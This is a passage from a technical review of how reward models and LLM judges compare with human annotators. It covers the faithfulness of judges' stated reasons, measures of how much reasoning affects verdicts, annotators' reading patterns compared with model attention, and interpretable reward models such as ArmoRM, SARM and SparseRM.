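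For his third experiment, which concerns labels rather than reasons, Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank by more than half. The larger model's gap halved when about 33% of the labels were reversed. The paper presents this as a consequence of choice blindness, but the link is weak because participants in the first experiment made their choices before the switch, and no ordinary annotation platform switches the responses afterwards.

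### Whether a model's reasons produce its verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested LLM judges with a method closer to the stockings experiment. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one by older software that copies sentences from the original. The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed only what the judges were told about their source. A judge might see no labels, correct labels, reversed labels, or an impressive badge that gave no information about quality.

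If reversing an authorship label changes the verdict, the judge is not relying on the text alone. Tapwal and colleagues also looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same but the explanation changed. For example, a judge might choose the same summary both times, but cite its completeness when there are no labels and its fluent style when a label attributes it to a language model. At least one of those explanations is probably inaccurate, unless the label changed the judge's reasons without changing its choice.

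The researchers report substantial shifts of this kind with both misleading labels and meaningless badges. Asking the judge to collect its evidence first made it much more stable. The judge writes notes on each summary with quotations from the source, may not edit them afterwards, and must base its scores and final ranking on them.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because the judge may rely on a cue that the researchers didn't vary. An explanation that changes with the badge can also be faithful, for example if the judge says that it preferred a summary because of the badge. But if the notes do determine the scores, the written reasons at least affect the verdict.

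A more general test is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the verdict changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this into a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They let the model write out its full reasoning and answer, then make it answer again after only the first token of the reasoning, the first two, and so on. The formula is:

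CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them.

Suppose two judges each give response A a probability of 0.95 after all their reasoning. The first judge's probability was 0.95 throughout, so its CIR is 0 and its reasons had no effect on the verdict. The second judge's probability stayed at 0.5 until the end, which gives a CIR of about 0.21 (using base-2 logarithms). A CIR of 0.2 would therefore be high for a judge choosing between two responses, although it might be unremarkable on a puzzle with hundreds of possible answers.

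Yu and colleagues applied the measure to a small Qwen model before and after training it on 40 kinds of reasoning puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On puzzles where the reasoning had little effect, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well. The model had become more accurate without depending on the reasoning it wrote. Showing it a few good examples of reasoning before training, or adding CIR to the reward, largely fixed this.

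These were small models solving puzzles, so the figures may not carry over to judging responses. But their reward had the same basic design as the verdict-only reward for generative reward models, and the verdict-only reward also made those models' reasons less specific. It would be worth measuring CIR in the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained, to see whether the more human-like reasons also had more effect on the verdict.

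A low score on this kind of test may partly reflect where the answer appears in the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) inserted one sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the reasoning, leaving the original steps unchanged. The score on an older test that also cuts reasoning short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence was. A judge that states its verdict early may therefore score lower than one that states it late, even if both depend equally on their reasoning. Using such scores as a reward also encouraged less informative reasoning.

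Only part of the reasoning may affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that the answer often becomes fixed abruptly, well before the reasoning ends. Later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer was fixed shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

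This complicates the Qwen team's measure, in which models list five reasons in order of importance. If a model's verdict is settled after the first reason, the other four may have no influence on it, yet each can earn as much credit as the first. Models such as o3 also reason at length before their visible answer, so they may reach a verdict before writing any of the listed reasons. The list would then be a summary written afterwards, much like an annotator's comment.

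### Models that report weights they have learned

The tests so far can show that a stated reason had no effect, but they don't check whether a model can describe its own priorities correctly. To check that, researchers need to know the priorities in advance. Plunkett and colleagues set them by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices with randomly generated weights.

The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. One customer, Macbeth, was shopping for a flat, and the flats differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each customer, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. They trained each model on 50 of each customer's choices but never showed it the weights.

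After this training, the weights recovered from the models' new choices correlated with the ones the researchers had drawn at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones the models actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. Common sense could not explain these correlations, because the weights were random. Versions without the training gave almost unrelated answers (0.10 and −0.01).

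A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for customers whose weights were not in those examples. It also raised the correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70 for new customers whose weights the researchers had not set. This is close to the best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite, although the human study used different choices.

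A model's account of its priorities can contain real information about how it chooses, which is evidence against dismissing all such accounts as invention. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports explain only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so large errors remain. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were examining their own decision process. The training on choices may have taught the models both to choose low ceilings and to describe themselves as preferring them, without either ability drawing on the other.

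The researchers also gave the model a list of numerical attributes, whereas a generative reward model has to work out whether a response is inaccurate or padded before it can weigh those flaws. The same design could test a generative reward model if researchers trained it with known weights for accuracy, length and tone, then compared its written reasons with those weights.

### What a match can show

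When a model and an annotator both say that a slogan is too long, the safest conclusion is that both can detect the problem. This matters because a judge can't base its choice on a fault it can't detect. A high score on Rationale Consistency is therefore good evidence that a model can make many of the intermediate judgements people mention, and it rules out some of the simplest shortcuts as a full description of the model's abilities.

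The shared reason may not have decided either choice. The annotator may have preferred response B at first glance and noticed the long slogans when asked to explain. The model may have chosen B for its layout and then generated the kind of criticism people usually write. Their explanations would still match, even though the choices could rest on different cues. Training a model to give human-like reasons makes this harder to rule out, because the match is then partly a result of that training.

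Written reasons can also differ even when the judgments behind them are similar. An annotator may mention one fault and a model another, even though both noticed both faults and gave them similar weight. If reasons are limited to five, or the annotator is in a hurry, much of what influenced the choice may be left out.

Stated reasons are most useful as predictions that researchers can test. In the advert example, o3 and the annotators both gave exceeding the limit as a reason against response A. If length affected their choices, trimming A's slogans to under 100 characters should make both o3 and the annotators more likely to choose A, and by similar amounts if they give length similar weight. For o3-mini, researchers could delete only the heading that describes response B's adverts as under 100 characters and check whether the model still picks B.

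## Annotators' reading compared with model attention

Annotators' written reasons for a choice are only as reliable as their knowledge of why they made it. Recordings of how they read avoid that problem because they show which words a person looked at, in what order and for how long. Researchers have compared these recordings with a language model's attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each token draws on the others. The two measure very different things, although both appear to show which text gets attention.

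### What eye and mouse tracking record

An eye tracker estimates many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. A reader's eyes pause briefly on one spot and then jump to another, taking in no visual information during the jump. Researchers use these pauses, called fixations, to calculate measures for each word, such as the number of fixations and the total reading time.

A person can read a word without looking directly at it. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who read from left to right take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they fixate on and 14 or 15 to the right.

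The recording also doesn't show what the reader thought of a word. An annotator who pauses on the dose of a painkiller may be checking it, doubting it, or struggling with the name of the drug.

Precise eye trackers need a laboratory, so some researchers track the mouse instead. They blur the text and reveal only the part under the cursor, so the cursor has to follow the reader's attention. This makes reading slower and less natural.

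Without the blur, the cursor is a less reliable guide to where people are looking. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the cursor and, through a webcam, the gaze of 59 online workers reading AI responses. Cursor and gaze were weakly correlated on short responses but strongly correlated on longer ones, because people had to move the mouse to scroll.

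### How annotators read two responses

The most detailed record of annotators' reading is PreferRead, described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). De Langis, Walker and colleagues built it from 1,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, so every pair had three annotators. The prompt and both responses were blurred until the annotator moved the cursor over them.

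In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a section they had already left. In 38.4% of cases, they re-read the response they eventually chose, compared with 25.4% for the one they rejected and 26.1% for the prompt. Among those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators returned to the chosen response as a final check before submitting. But the annotators may instead have formed their preference during that second reading. The cursor may also have passed over the chosen response on its way to record the choice, although the researchers counted a section as read only if the cursor stayed there for at least a second.

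Annotators also skipped more words in the response they rejected, about 22 on average compared with 16 in the one they chose. Most of the skipped words were near the end. People may often decide that a response is worse before they finish it, in which case a mistake in its last line doesn't influence them. An ordinary reward model processes every token before it produces a score.

About 18% of annotators went back and forth between the two responses, and this was more common among those who disagreed about the winner. Re-reading in general was more common among those who agreed. Both patterns make sense if close pairs cause hesitation as well as disagreement, but most of the differences were small:

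| Measure | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words uncovered for at least 160 ms | 58% | 57% |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. The formula for this chance-corrected measure is:

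α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the left and right responses each win half the time, two annotators would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. An alpha of 0.25 then means that they agreed on 62.5%. The alpha in MultiPref was similar, at 0.268.

### How similar two readers are

The last row of the table shows roughly how closely two people's reading matches, which gives a human ceiling for comparison. De Langis and colleagues divided the number of words that both annotators focused on by the number that at least one of them focused on. If two people each focused on 50 words, an overlap of 0.16 means they shared about 14. Even annotators who chose the same response mostly focused on different words, so a reward model could differ greatly from any one annotator and still match them as closely as another person would.

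The difference between 0.16 and 0.13 is weaker evidence. Its p-value was 0.021, which the researchers describe as approaching significance because they corrected for multiple tests. It remains unclear whether people who focus on the same words are more likely to agree.

The overlap of 0.16 between two annotators is also hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Two people who each picked 28% of the words at random would overlap by the same amount. Annotators uncovered 58% of the words for at least 160 milliseconds, and two people picking that share at random would overlap by about 0.41. The researchers must therefore have counted far fewer words as focused, or calculated the overlap differently from how they describe it. Either way, two annotators' focus may have been no more alike than chance.

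Chang and colleagues also found large differences between readers. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the response. Where people looked also depended on the layout. They concentrated on the opening words of the response on the right, but on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the following lines. A model's attention could therefore match people's reading better in one layout than in another.

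### Correlations between reading and attention

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, compared people's eye movements directly with attention inside reward models. They chose 360 prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations rated by volunteers, and took the two responses to each prompt that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart. They assigned each prompt to three of their 24 participants. Each participant evaluated 30 prompts, reading the two responses on separate screens before picking one.

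To measure a model's attention, the researchers averaged the weights across each layer's attention heads, the components that calculate them. They then added up the attention each token received and combined the tokens into words. For each response, they calculated the rank correlation between these totals and people's reading measures. They repeated this for every layer and used the layer with the highest correlation, which makes each model look as human-like as possible.

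The three reward models were UltraRM-13B, Eurus-RM-7B and QRM-Llama3.1-8B. Their attention correlated more strongly with people's reading when the input included the prompt as well as the response. This is expected, since the participants had read the prompt first and reward models normally receive it too.

Preference training did not seem to cause the resemblance between attention and reading. The highest correlations came from BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words and had never learned to judge responses. The plain version of Llama 3.1 also generally had higher correlations than QRM-Llama3.1-8B, but this is limited evidence because QRM's developers kept the underlying network fixed while training the model to predict ratings, so that stage could not have changed its attention.

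Some of the correlation probably comes from word length. People spend more time on longer words, and in this dataset word length and total reading time had an average correlation of 0.43. Long words also tend to contain more tokens, and the researchers added up the attention to all the tokens in a word. A model's attention could therefore match human reading times to some extent just because both increase with word length. Comparing only words of similar length would show how much of the match remains.

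The study also doesn't report how well one participant's reading times correlated with another's, so it gives no human ceiling for the models' correlations. The researchers averaged reading times across participants who read the same response. This removes some of the noise from individual readers and could let a model correlate better with the average than a single person does.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also report that participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses. However, "rejected" refers to the original volunteers' ranking, which matched the participants' own choices only 58% of the time, so participants had preferred many of the responses labelled as rejected. The higher-ranked responses were also longer, and people may spend less time per word on longer texts.

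### Why attention weights are a poor record of a decision

Even a high correlation would not show that a reward model based its score on the words people read most closely. An attention head calculates

output = Σ (weight of token j × value of token j)

where the value is a list of numbers that the network computes from the token's current hidden state. Suppose that a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and that their values are the single numbers 0.1 and 2. They contribute 0.08 and 0.4 to the output, so the token with a quarter of the weight has five times the effect.

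The hidden state at a word's position also contains information from earlier words. In the sentence "The dose is not safe", attention to "safe" in a later layer may mostly transmit the information that "not" came before it. The rest of the network can also discard or reverse what an attention head passes on.

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions since at least 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights in text classifiers often did not match other measures of a word's importance, and that they could often replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

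Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one prediction at a time, although a model learns them together with everything else. When they trained whole models to use different attention weights, those weights were less useful as a guide to the task. In their view, attention can be one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

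Neither paper supports treating attention as a direct record of what caused a decision, though both studied networks much simpler than today's reward models. Changing the input or the network's internal activity is a better test of what caused the decision.

In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data, divided each prompt and response into ten equal parts, and masked them one after another from the front. Accuracy stayed roughly level until 80% of the text was hidden, then fell sharply. Masking 80% of an average-length pair in PreferRead, which comes from the same data, would hide the whole prompt and about two-thirds of the response.

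The reward model could therefore choose about as well from the last third of a response, the part that annotators were most likely to skip, as from the full response. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model ignores the rest when it has the full text. People might also choose fairly well from the last third, so researchers would have to give annotators the same masked text before concluding that they differ from the model.

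### Training reward models on gaze

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave reward models gaze data, such as total reading time, alongside the text. For a model built on Llama 3, the best way of adding these measures raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2.

The gains are large, but the models without gaze data were weak. On HelpSteer2 they did little better than guessing, and one built on Mistral scored 41.2% on RewardBench, which is below chance. The test sets were also small, with 416 pairs from OASST1 and 364 from HelpSteer2.

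The gaze data came from a separate model, not from the annotators whose choices the reward models were predicting. This model predicted how long a typical reader would spend on each word, using only the text that the reward model already had, so its predictions can't contain any new information about the annotators. They may still help by marking which words are long, rare or difficult, so that a reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs doesn't have to learn this itself.

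Lee and colleagues extended the method to reflect how much people take in around each fixation. They spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, using the weight

exp(−(distance in tokens)² ÷ 2σ²)

with one value of σ for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. A larger σ means a wider spread. The reward model learned both values during training. Compared with a model that already used predicted gaze, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback.

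On OASST1, the learned spread averaged 0.80 to the left and 3.47 to the right, close to the one-to-four ratio in human reading. This human-like asymmetry does not explain most of the gain, however. A version with the same spread on both sides reached 74.2%, compared with 74.8% for the asymmetric version, and the difference was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider to the left.

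The improvement was also largest on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model rather than people. If the gaze features helped mainly by capturing how annotators decide, one would expect a larger improvement on labels from people. Lee and colleagues caution that their model doesn't directly estimate human attention.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) tests whether human gaze matters when training models to answer questions about charts and other images. Training on real gaze gave an accuracy of 55.9% and a gaze alignment of 1.04 bits per fixation, where a higher figure means a closer match to where people looked. Swapping the gaze recordings between examples cut alignment to 0.01 but left accuracy almost unchanged at 55.8%. A similar test on reward models would show whether their gains from gaze data depend on gaze that matches the text.

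The same paper reports a human ceiling, which OASST-ETC lacks. When the researchers split the human recordings in half and compared the two halves, alignment was 1.97, almost twice the figure for the model trained on real gaze. A model trained without gaze data reached 0.99, so some resemblance to human gaze can develop through training on the task alone.

Chang and colleagues used mouse and gaze recordings of the people whose choices they were predicting. Reward models correctly predicted about 55% of those choices from the text alone, while a classifier that also used features from the recordings predicted 64%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test pairs.

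Here the recordings do contain new information, but it is about a particular person's reaction. If someone reads one response to the end and abandons the other, a classifier can use that behavior to guess which one they liked, without judging either response.

### Scoring alone and comparing

The reading recordings also show a structural difference unrelated to attention weights. Annotators in PreferRead could move between the two responses, whereas an ordinary reward model gives response A the same score whichever response it is compared with.

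A reward model that scores responses separately can't compare them. Suppose response A recommends 400 mg of a painkiller and response B recommends 4,000 mg. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose will notice that the responses contradict each other and may look it up. The model can't detect the contradiction, so its judgment of the dose depends on what it learned about the drug in training. Separate scores also can't produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while people who compare each pair afresh may well have them.

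How much this matters depends partly on how people do the task. Participants in OASST-ETC rated each response on its own screen before choosing between them, which encourages something closer to separate scoring. Annotators who see both responses side by side can more easily compare them point by point.

Zang tried to give a reward model some of the benefits of comparing responses. A small teacher model read both responses together, and Zang trained the reward model to reproduce the teacher's attention between them, although the reward model still scored each response separately in use. GPT-4o compared responses from a language model trained with this reward model and one trained with an ordinary reward model. On helpfulness prompts, it rated the first model's response better in 37 of 100 cases and the second's in 24, with 39 ties. The teacher's attention did not come from people, so this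 improvement is not evidence that the reward model judges more as people do.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that reads several responses in one sequence and takes a score from the last token of each. Each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the second response's score can depend on the first response, but not the other way around. An annotator who finds a better answer in the second response can go back and reconsider the first. An LLM judge that receives both responses in one prompt is closer to the annotator, because it gives its verdict after reading both and can refer back to either while writing its reasons.

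## Reward models built from labelled parts

Attention weights show which tokens a network draws on, but not how it uses them. Some developers have built reward models whose score comes from named parts, so that people can see what contributed to it. ArmoRM, a 2024 model by Wang and colleagues, combines 19 predicted ratings of a response. Two models from 2025, SARM and SparseRM, instead use features that a second network finds without labels.

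In ArmoRM and SARM, the named parts add up exactly to the score. The sum resembles a person's decision only if the names are accurate and people combine the same qualities in a similar way.

### How ArmoRM computes a score

Wang and colleagues started with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3, replaced its last layer and left the rest unchanged. The resulting model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads in place of a single reward direction. Each head uses its own weight vector to predict one kind of rating from the last token's hidden state. They fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

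A small network, called the gate, sets how much each rating counts. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when a prompt asks for help with maths. Wang and colleagues trained the gate to predict choices in ten preference datasets while keeping the heads fixed.

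Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so a plain weighted sum would have favoured long responses. ArmoRM therefore corrects each rating before applying the gate's weights:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

score = Σ (gate weight × corrected rating)

The researchers chose a separate λ for each quality so that the corrected ratings had no rank correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses that GPT-4 had rated.

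Suppose ArmoRM scores the short, correct response about the painkiller dose from the earlier example. With only three qualities, a verbosity rating of 0.4 and invented numbers throughout, the calculation would be:

| Quality | Rating | λ | Corrected rating | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
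| Safety | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The score is 0.74. The longer response with the wrong dose might have a helpfulness rating of 0.9 and a verbosity rating of 0.8. The correction would lower its helpfulness to 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the short response's.

This design limits how closely ArmoRM's final step can match human judgment. The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for both responses. An annotator might start out looking for accuracy but care mostly about safety after finding dangerous advice in one response, and the gate can't make that change. Some people might also reject any response that contains a false statement, but the weighted sum has no such rule. ArmoRM could still behave as if it had one, because all 19 heads use the same hidden state and one false statement might lower many ratings at once.

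### What the correction for verbosity removes

The correction doesn't guarantee that ArmoRM's final score is independent of length. It removes the correlation for each rating separately, in one dataset, but the gate combines the ratings differently for each prompt. The verbosity rating also predicts how verbose annotators would find a response, rather than counting its words.

The correction can also penalize detail that people value, because it lowers the rating of a long response whether the extra text is useful or padding. The developers' decision that verbosity should not raise the score is a reasonable design choice, but it isn't evidence of how people judge.

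### The 2024 result

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult chat and 11 on reasoning, but fell by 2.5 on ordinary chat. Both models process the text with the same network, so the gain came from the new final layers and the data used to fit them. That data included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of maths solutions, which may explain part of the improvement in reasoning. Wang and colleagues don't report results without the gate or the correction, so it's unclear how much each helped.

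The result is now mainly of historical interest, because ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, below several newer models of the same size. People still use ArmoRM, though. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models and found that ArmoRM was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models among them in July 2026.

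Besides making no comparison with annotators, the original paper doesn't report how well the heads predict new ratings of the kind they learned from.

### Whether the labels are accurate

Each head is named after the ratings it learned to predict. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one fitted to HelpSteer, which about 200 annotators in the United States rated, and one fitted to UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters and instructions differed. The honesty head was also fitted to UltraFeedback, so it predicts how honest GPT-4 would consider a response, which may differ from a person's judgment.

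Raters can also show a halo effect, in which their impression of one quality, or of the whole response, influences their ratings of other qualities. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that online workers gave less varied scores when they rated several criteria at once, which probably reflects this effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, suggests that GPT-4's ratings do not suffer more from this halo effect than people's. It compared language models with two human raters on each of two sets of essays, using the same measure of halo for everyone. On one set, the typical model had a halo score of 0.19, and the people scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the typical model scored 0.37, and the people scored 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the worse of the two people. However, essays differ from AI responses, and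 according to the study, halo scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them.

If annotators' correctness ratings partly reflect how much they liked a response, the predictions of a head that matches those ratings well will too. The head would then judge more like the annotators than a pure measure of correctness would, even though the label "correctness" would describe it less accurately.

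The published evidence on ArmoRM's labels is indirect because it does not compare the model's 19 labelled heads. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) instead compared four directions inside ArmoRM that represent broad qualities. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95. Two directions with a similarity of 0.95 would separate most responses in nearly the same way. In a Skywork reward model without labelled heads, the range was 0.53 to 0.92, so the most similar qualities overlapped about as much in both models. The library could also compare ArmoRM's heads directly.

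Some overlap between ratings is legitimate, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) bases its theory on the assumption that ratings of separate qualities generally rise with overall preference. But it is hard to tell how much of the overlap is real. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a language model rated customer-service conversations on several scales. Ratings of the agent and the outcome closely followed the overall verdict, while ratings of the product and the customer's effort were more distinct. The study could not fully determine whether the conversations really went well or badly in all respects, or whether the model had made its ratings consistent with one another.

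A single label can also cover several abilities. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that ArmoRM's final score was higher for the safe response than for the unsafe one in 84.8% of pairs overall. The figure was 76.4% for pairs about discrimination and 90.5% in its best category. They didn't test the safety head separately, so the weaker result on discrimination could come from that head, the gate, or the other ratings.

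Counterfactual pairs would allow a more direct test. Adding one false statement to a response should lower its correctness and truthfulness ratings much more than its coherence rating. The two helpfulness heads should also agree with each other more than either agrees with the honesty head.

The answer matters because other researchers use individual heads as measurements. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small language model on combinations of ArmoRM's ratings, such as honesty and safety, and evaluated it on five individual heads. If the honesty head mostly measures general quality, a higher honesty rating doesn't show that the language model became more honest.

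### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

ArmoRM's developers chose the qualities first and then looked for them in the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder instead finds features first, and people or other models name them afterwards. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cautions that its list of features may be incomplete.

The method is useful because a single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning by itself. The autoencoder converts the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. In the version that SARM uses, the two steps are

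z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the hidden state, z is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Since only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to specialise in something that recurs in the text, such as arithmetic or insults.

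### SARM

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used these features to build a reward model called SARM. (This is not the group that studied disagreement in MultiPref.) They first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million passages of web text. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any one response.

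The researchers then discarded the later half of the network and attached a weight to each feature, so that

score = Σ (strength of feature i × weight of feature i)

Training on 80,000 preference pairs adjusted the weights and the remaining layers but left the autoencoder fixed. The feature named "ethical considerations" has a weight of 0.000706, and the one named "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877. If a response activated only these two features, with hypothetical strengths of 3 and 5, its score would be 0.0021 − 0.0044 = −0.0023.

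On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights reduced SARM's score to 68.4. A model can therefore have a readable final step without losing accuracy, although these scores don't show that the feature names are right.

Zhang and colleagues named the features by collecting responses that activated each one and asking GPT-4o to describe what the responses had in common. Some of the published examples fit the feature names poorly. The text that activated "ethical considerations" includes a polite offer to answer further questions. One example for "derogatory and offensive" is advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

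Such errors could hide a shortcut. If a polite closing line activates the "ethical considerations" feature, a response could score higher for being polite, while the gain appears under ethics in the breakdown. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not match the concepts people want.

They also took the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and stayed roughly the same for all other responses, including the rejected responses to those prompts.

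Part of this result follows from the formula, because increasing a positive weight raises the score of every response that activates the feature. The useful finding is that the feature was mostly active in safe responses. The feature might still detect something narrower than safety, such as the standard wording of a refusal. The paper shows how the scores shifted but not whether the model's choices improved. More generally, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how easy features are to interpret and how useful they are for controlling a language model.

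Zhang and colleagues gave ten examples of features, in which those associated with preferred responses had positive weights and those associated with rejected responses had negative ones. One would expect this from weights fitted to preference labels. They didn't compare the weights with people's, so the examples don't show whether people give the same features similar importance.

### SparseRM

SparseRM uses a sparse autoencoder to choose what information to pass to a small scoring network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. (This is a different group from the one behind *DynaCF*.) For each feature, they calculated

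share of preferred responses that activate it − share of rejected responses that activate it

SparseRM keeps the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. Each feature has a direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the hidden state. SparseRM measures how far a response's hidden state points along each of these 256 directions and passes the results to the scoring network. That network can combine them in complicated ways, so the score is not a simple sum over features as it is in SARM.

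Liu and colleagues compared different inputs to the scoring network, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The figures are the percentages of pairs it judged correctly:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did almost as well as the ones SparseRM selected, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen features represent the particular qualities that matter. Information about which response is better seems to be spread widely through the hidden state.

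Liu and colleagues looked up the meanings of ten of the features in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of feature descriptions. They considered four relevant to judging whether a statement is correct. The catalogue describes these as wrong or untrue remarks, negation or disagreement, joking, and concluding statements. Only the first clearly concerns correctness. A feature for negation might help because true answers in this dataset often deny a popular myth, but relying on it would be a shortcut that doesn't check the facts.

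The names may also poorly describe what SparseRM measures. Neuronpedia describes text that activates a feature, but SparseRM measures the hidden state along the feature's direction even when the feature is inactive. Liu and colleagues didn't change individual features to see how the score responded, or compare the scoring network with people's priorities.

*SteerRM* (2026) notes that SARM and SparseRM are new reward models. Their features don't show what an existing reward model relies on. Researchers have to use other methods to investigate that.

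### From a readable model to a human-like one

ArmoRM scores a response by adding up its weighted ratings, so researchers know the model uses these weights, which they can't assume of weights recovered from choices. But the gate learned to set the weights by predicting choices, so when qualities overlap, the weights are as ambiguous as recovered ones and may not reflect what annotators cared about.

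The layers before the labelled parts are as hard to interpret as those of any other reward model. A correctness rating of 0.9 for the painkiller response could come from knowledge of the drug or from the text's confident tone. An annotator might give the same rating after looking up the dose. Matching ratings therefore can't show that the model and the annotator judged correctness in the same way.

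Labelled parts do make it easier to compare a reward model with people. Researchers could ask annotators to rate responses on the qualities that ArmoRM predicts and then choose between the responses. Comparing these ratings with ArmoRM's predictions would show whether the model and the annotators make similar intermediate judgements. Researchers could then fit weights to each annotator's choices, separately for different kinds of prompt, to see whether people also give safety more weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer.

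## Measurements and interventions inside ordinary reward models

Most reward models have no labelled parts, but researchers who have a model's weights can study how it reaches a score. They can calculate how much each layer adds to the score, or change a layer's activity and see whether the score changes. Changing the activity is the better test of what the score depends on, although researchers can easily change more than they intend.

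### How each layer adds to the score

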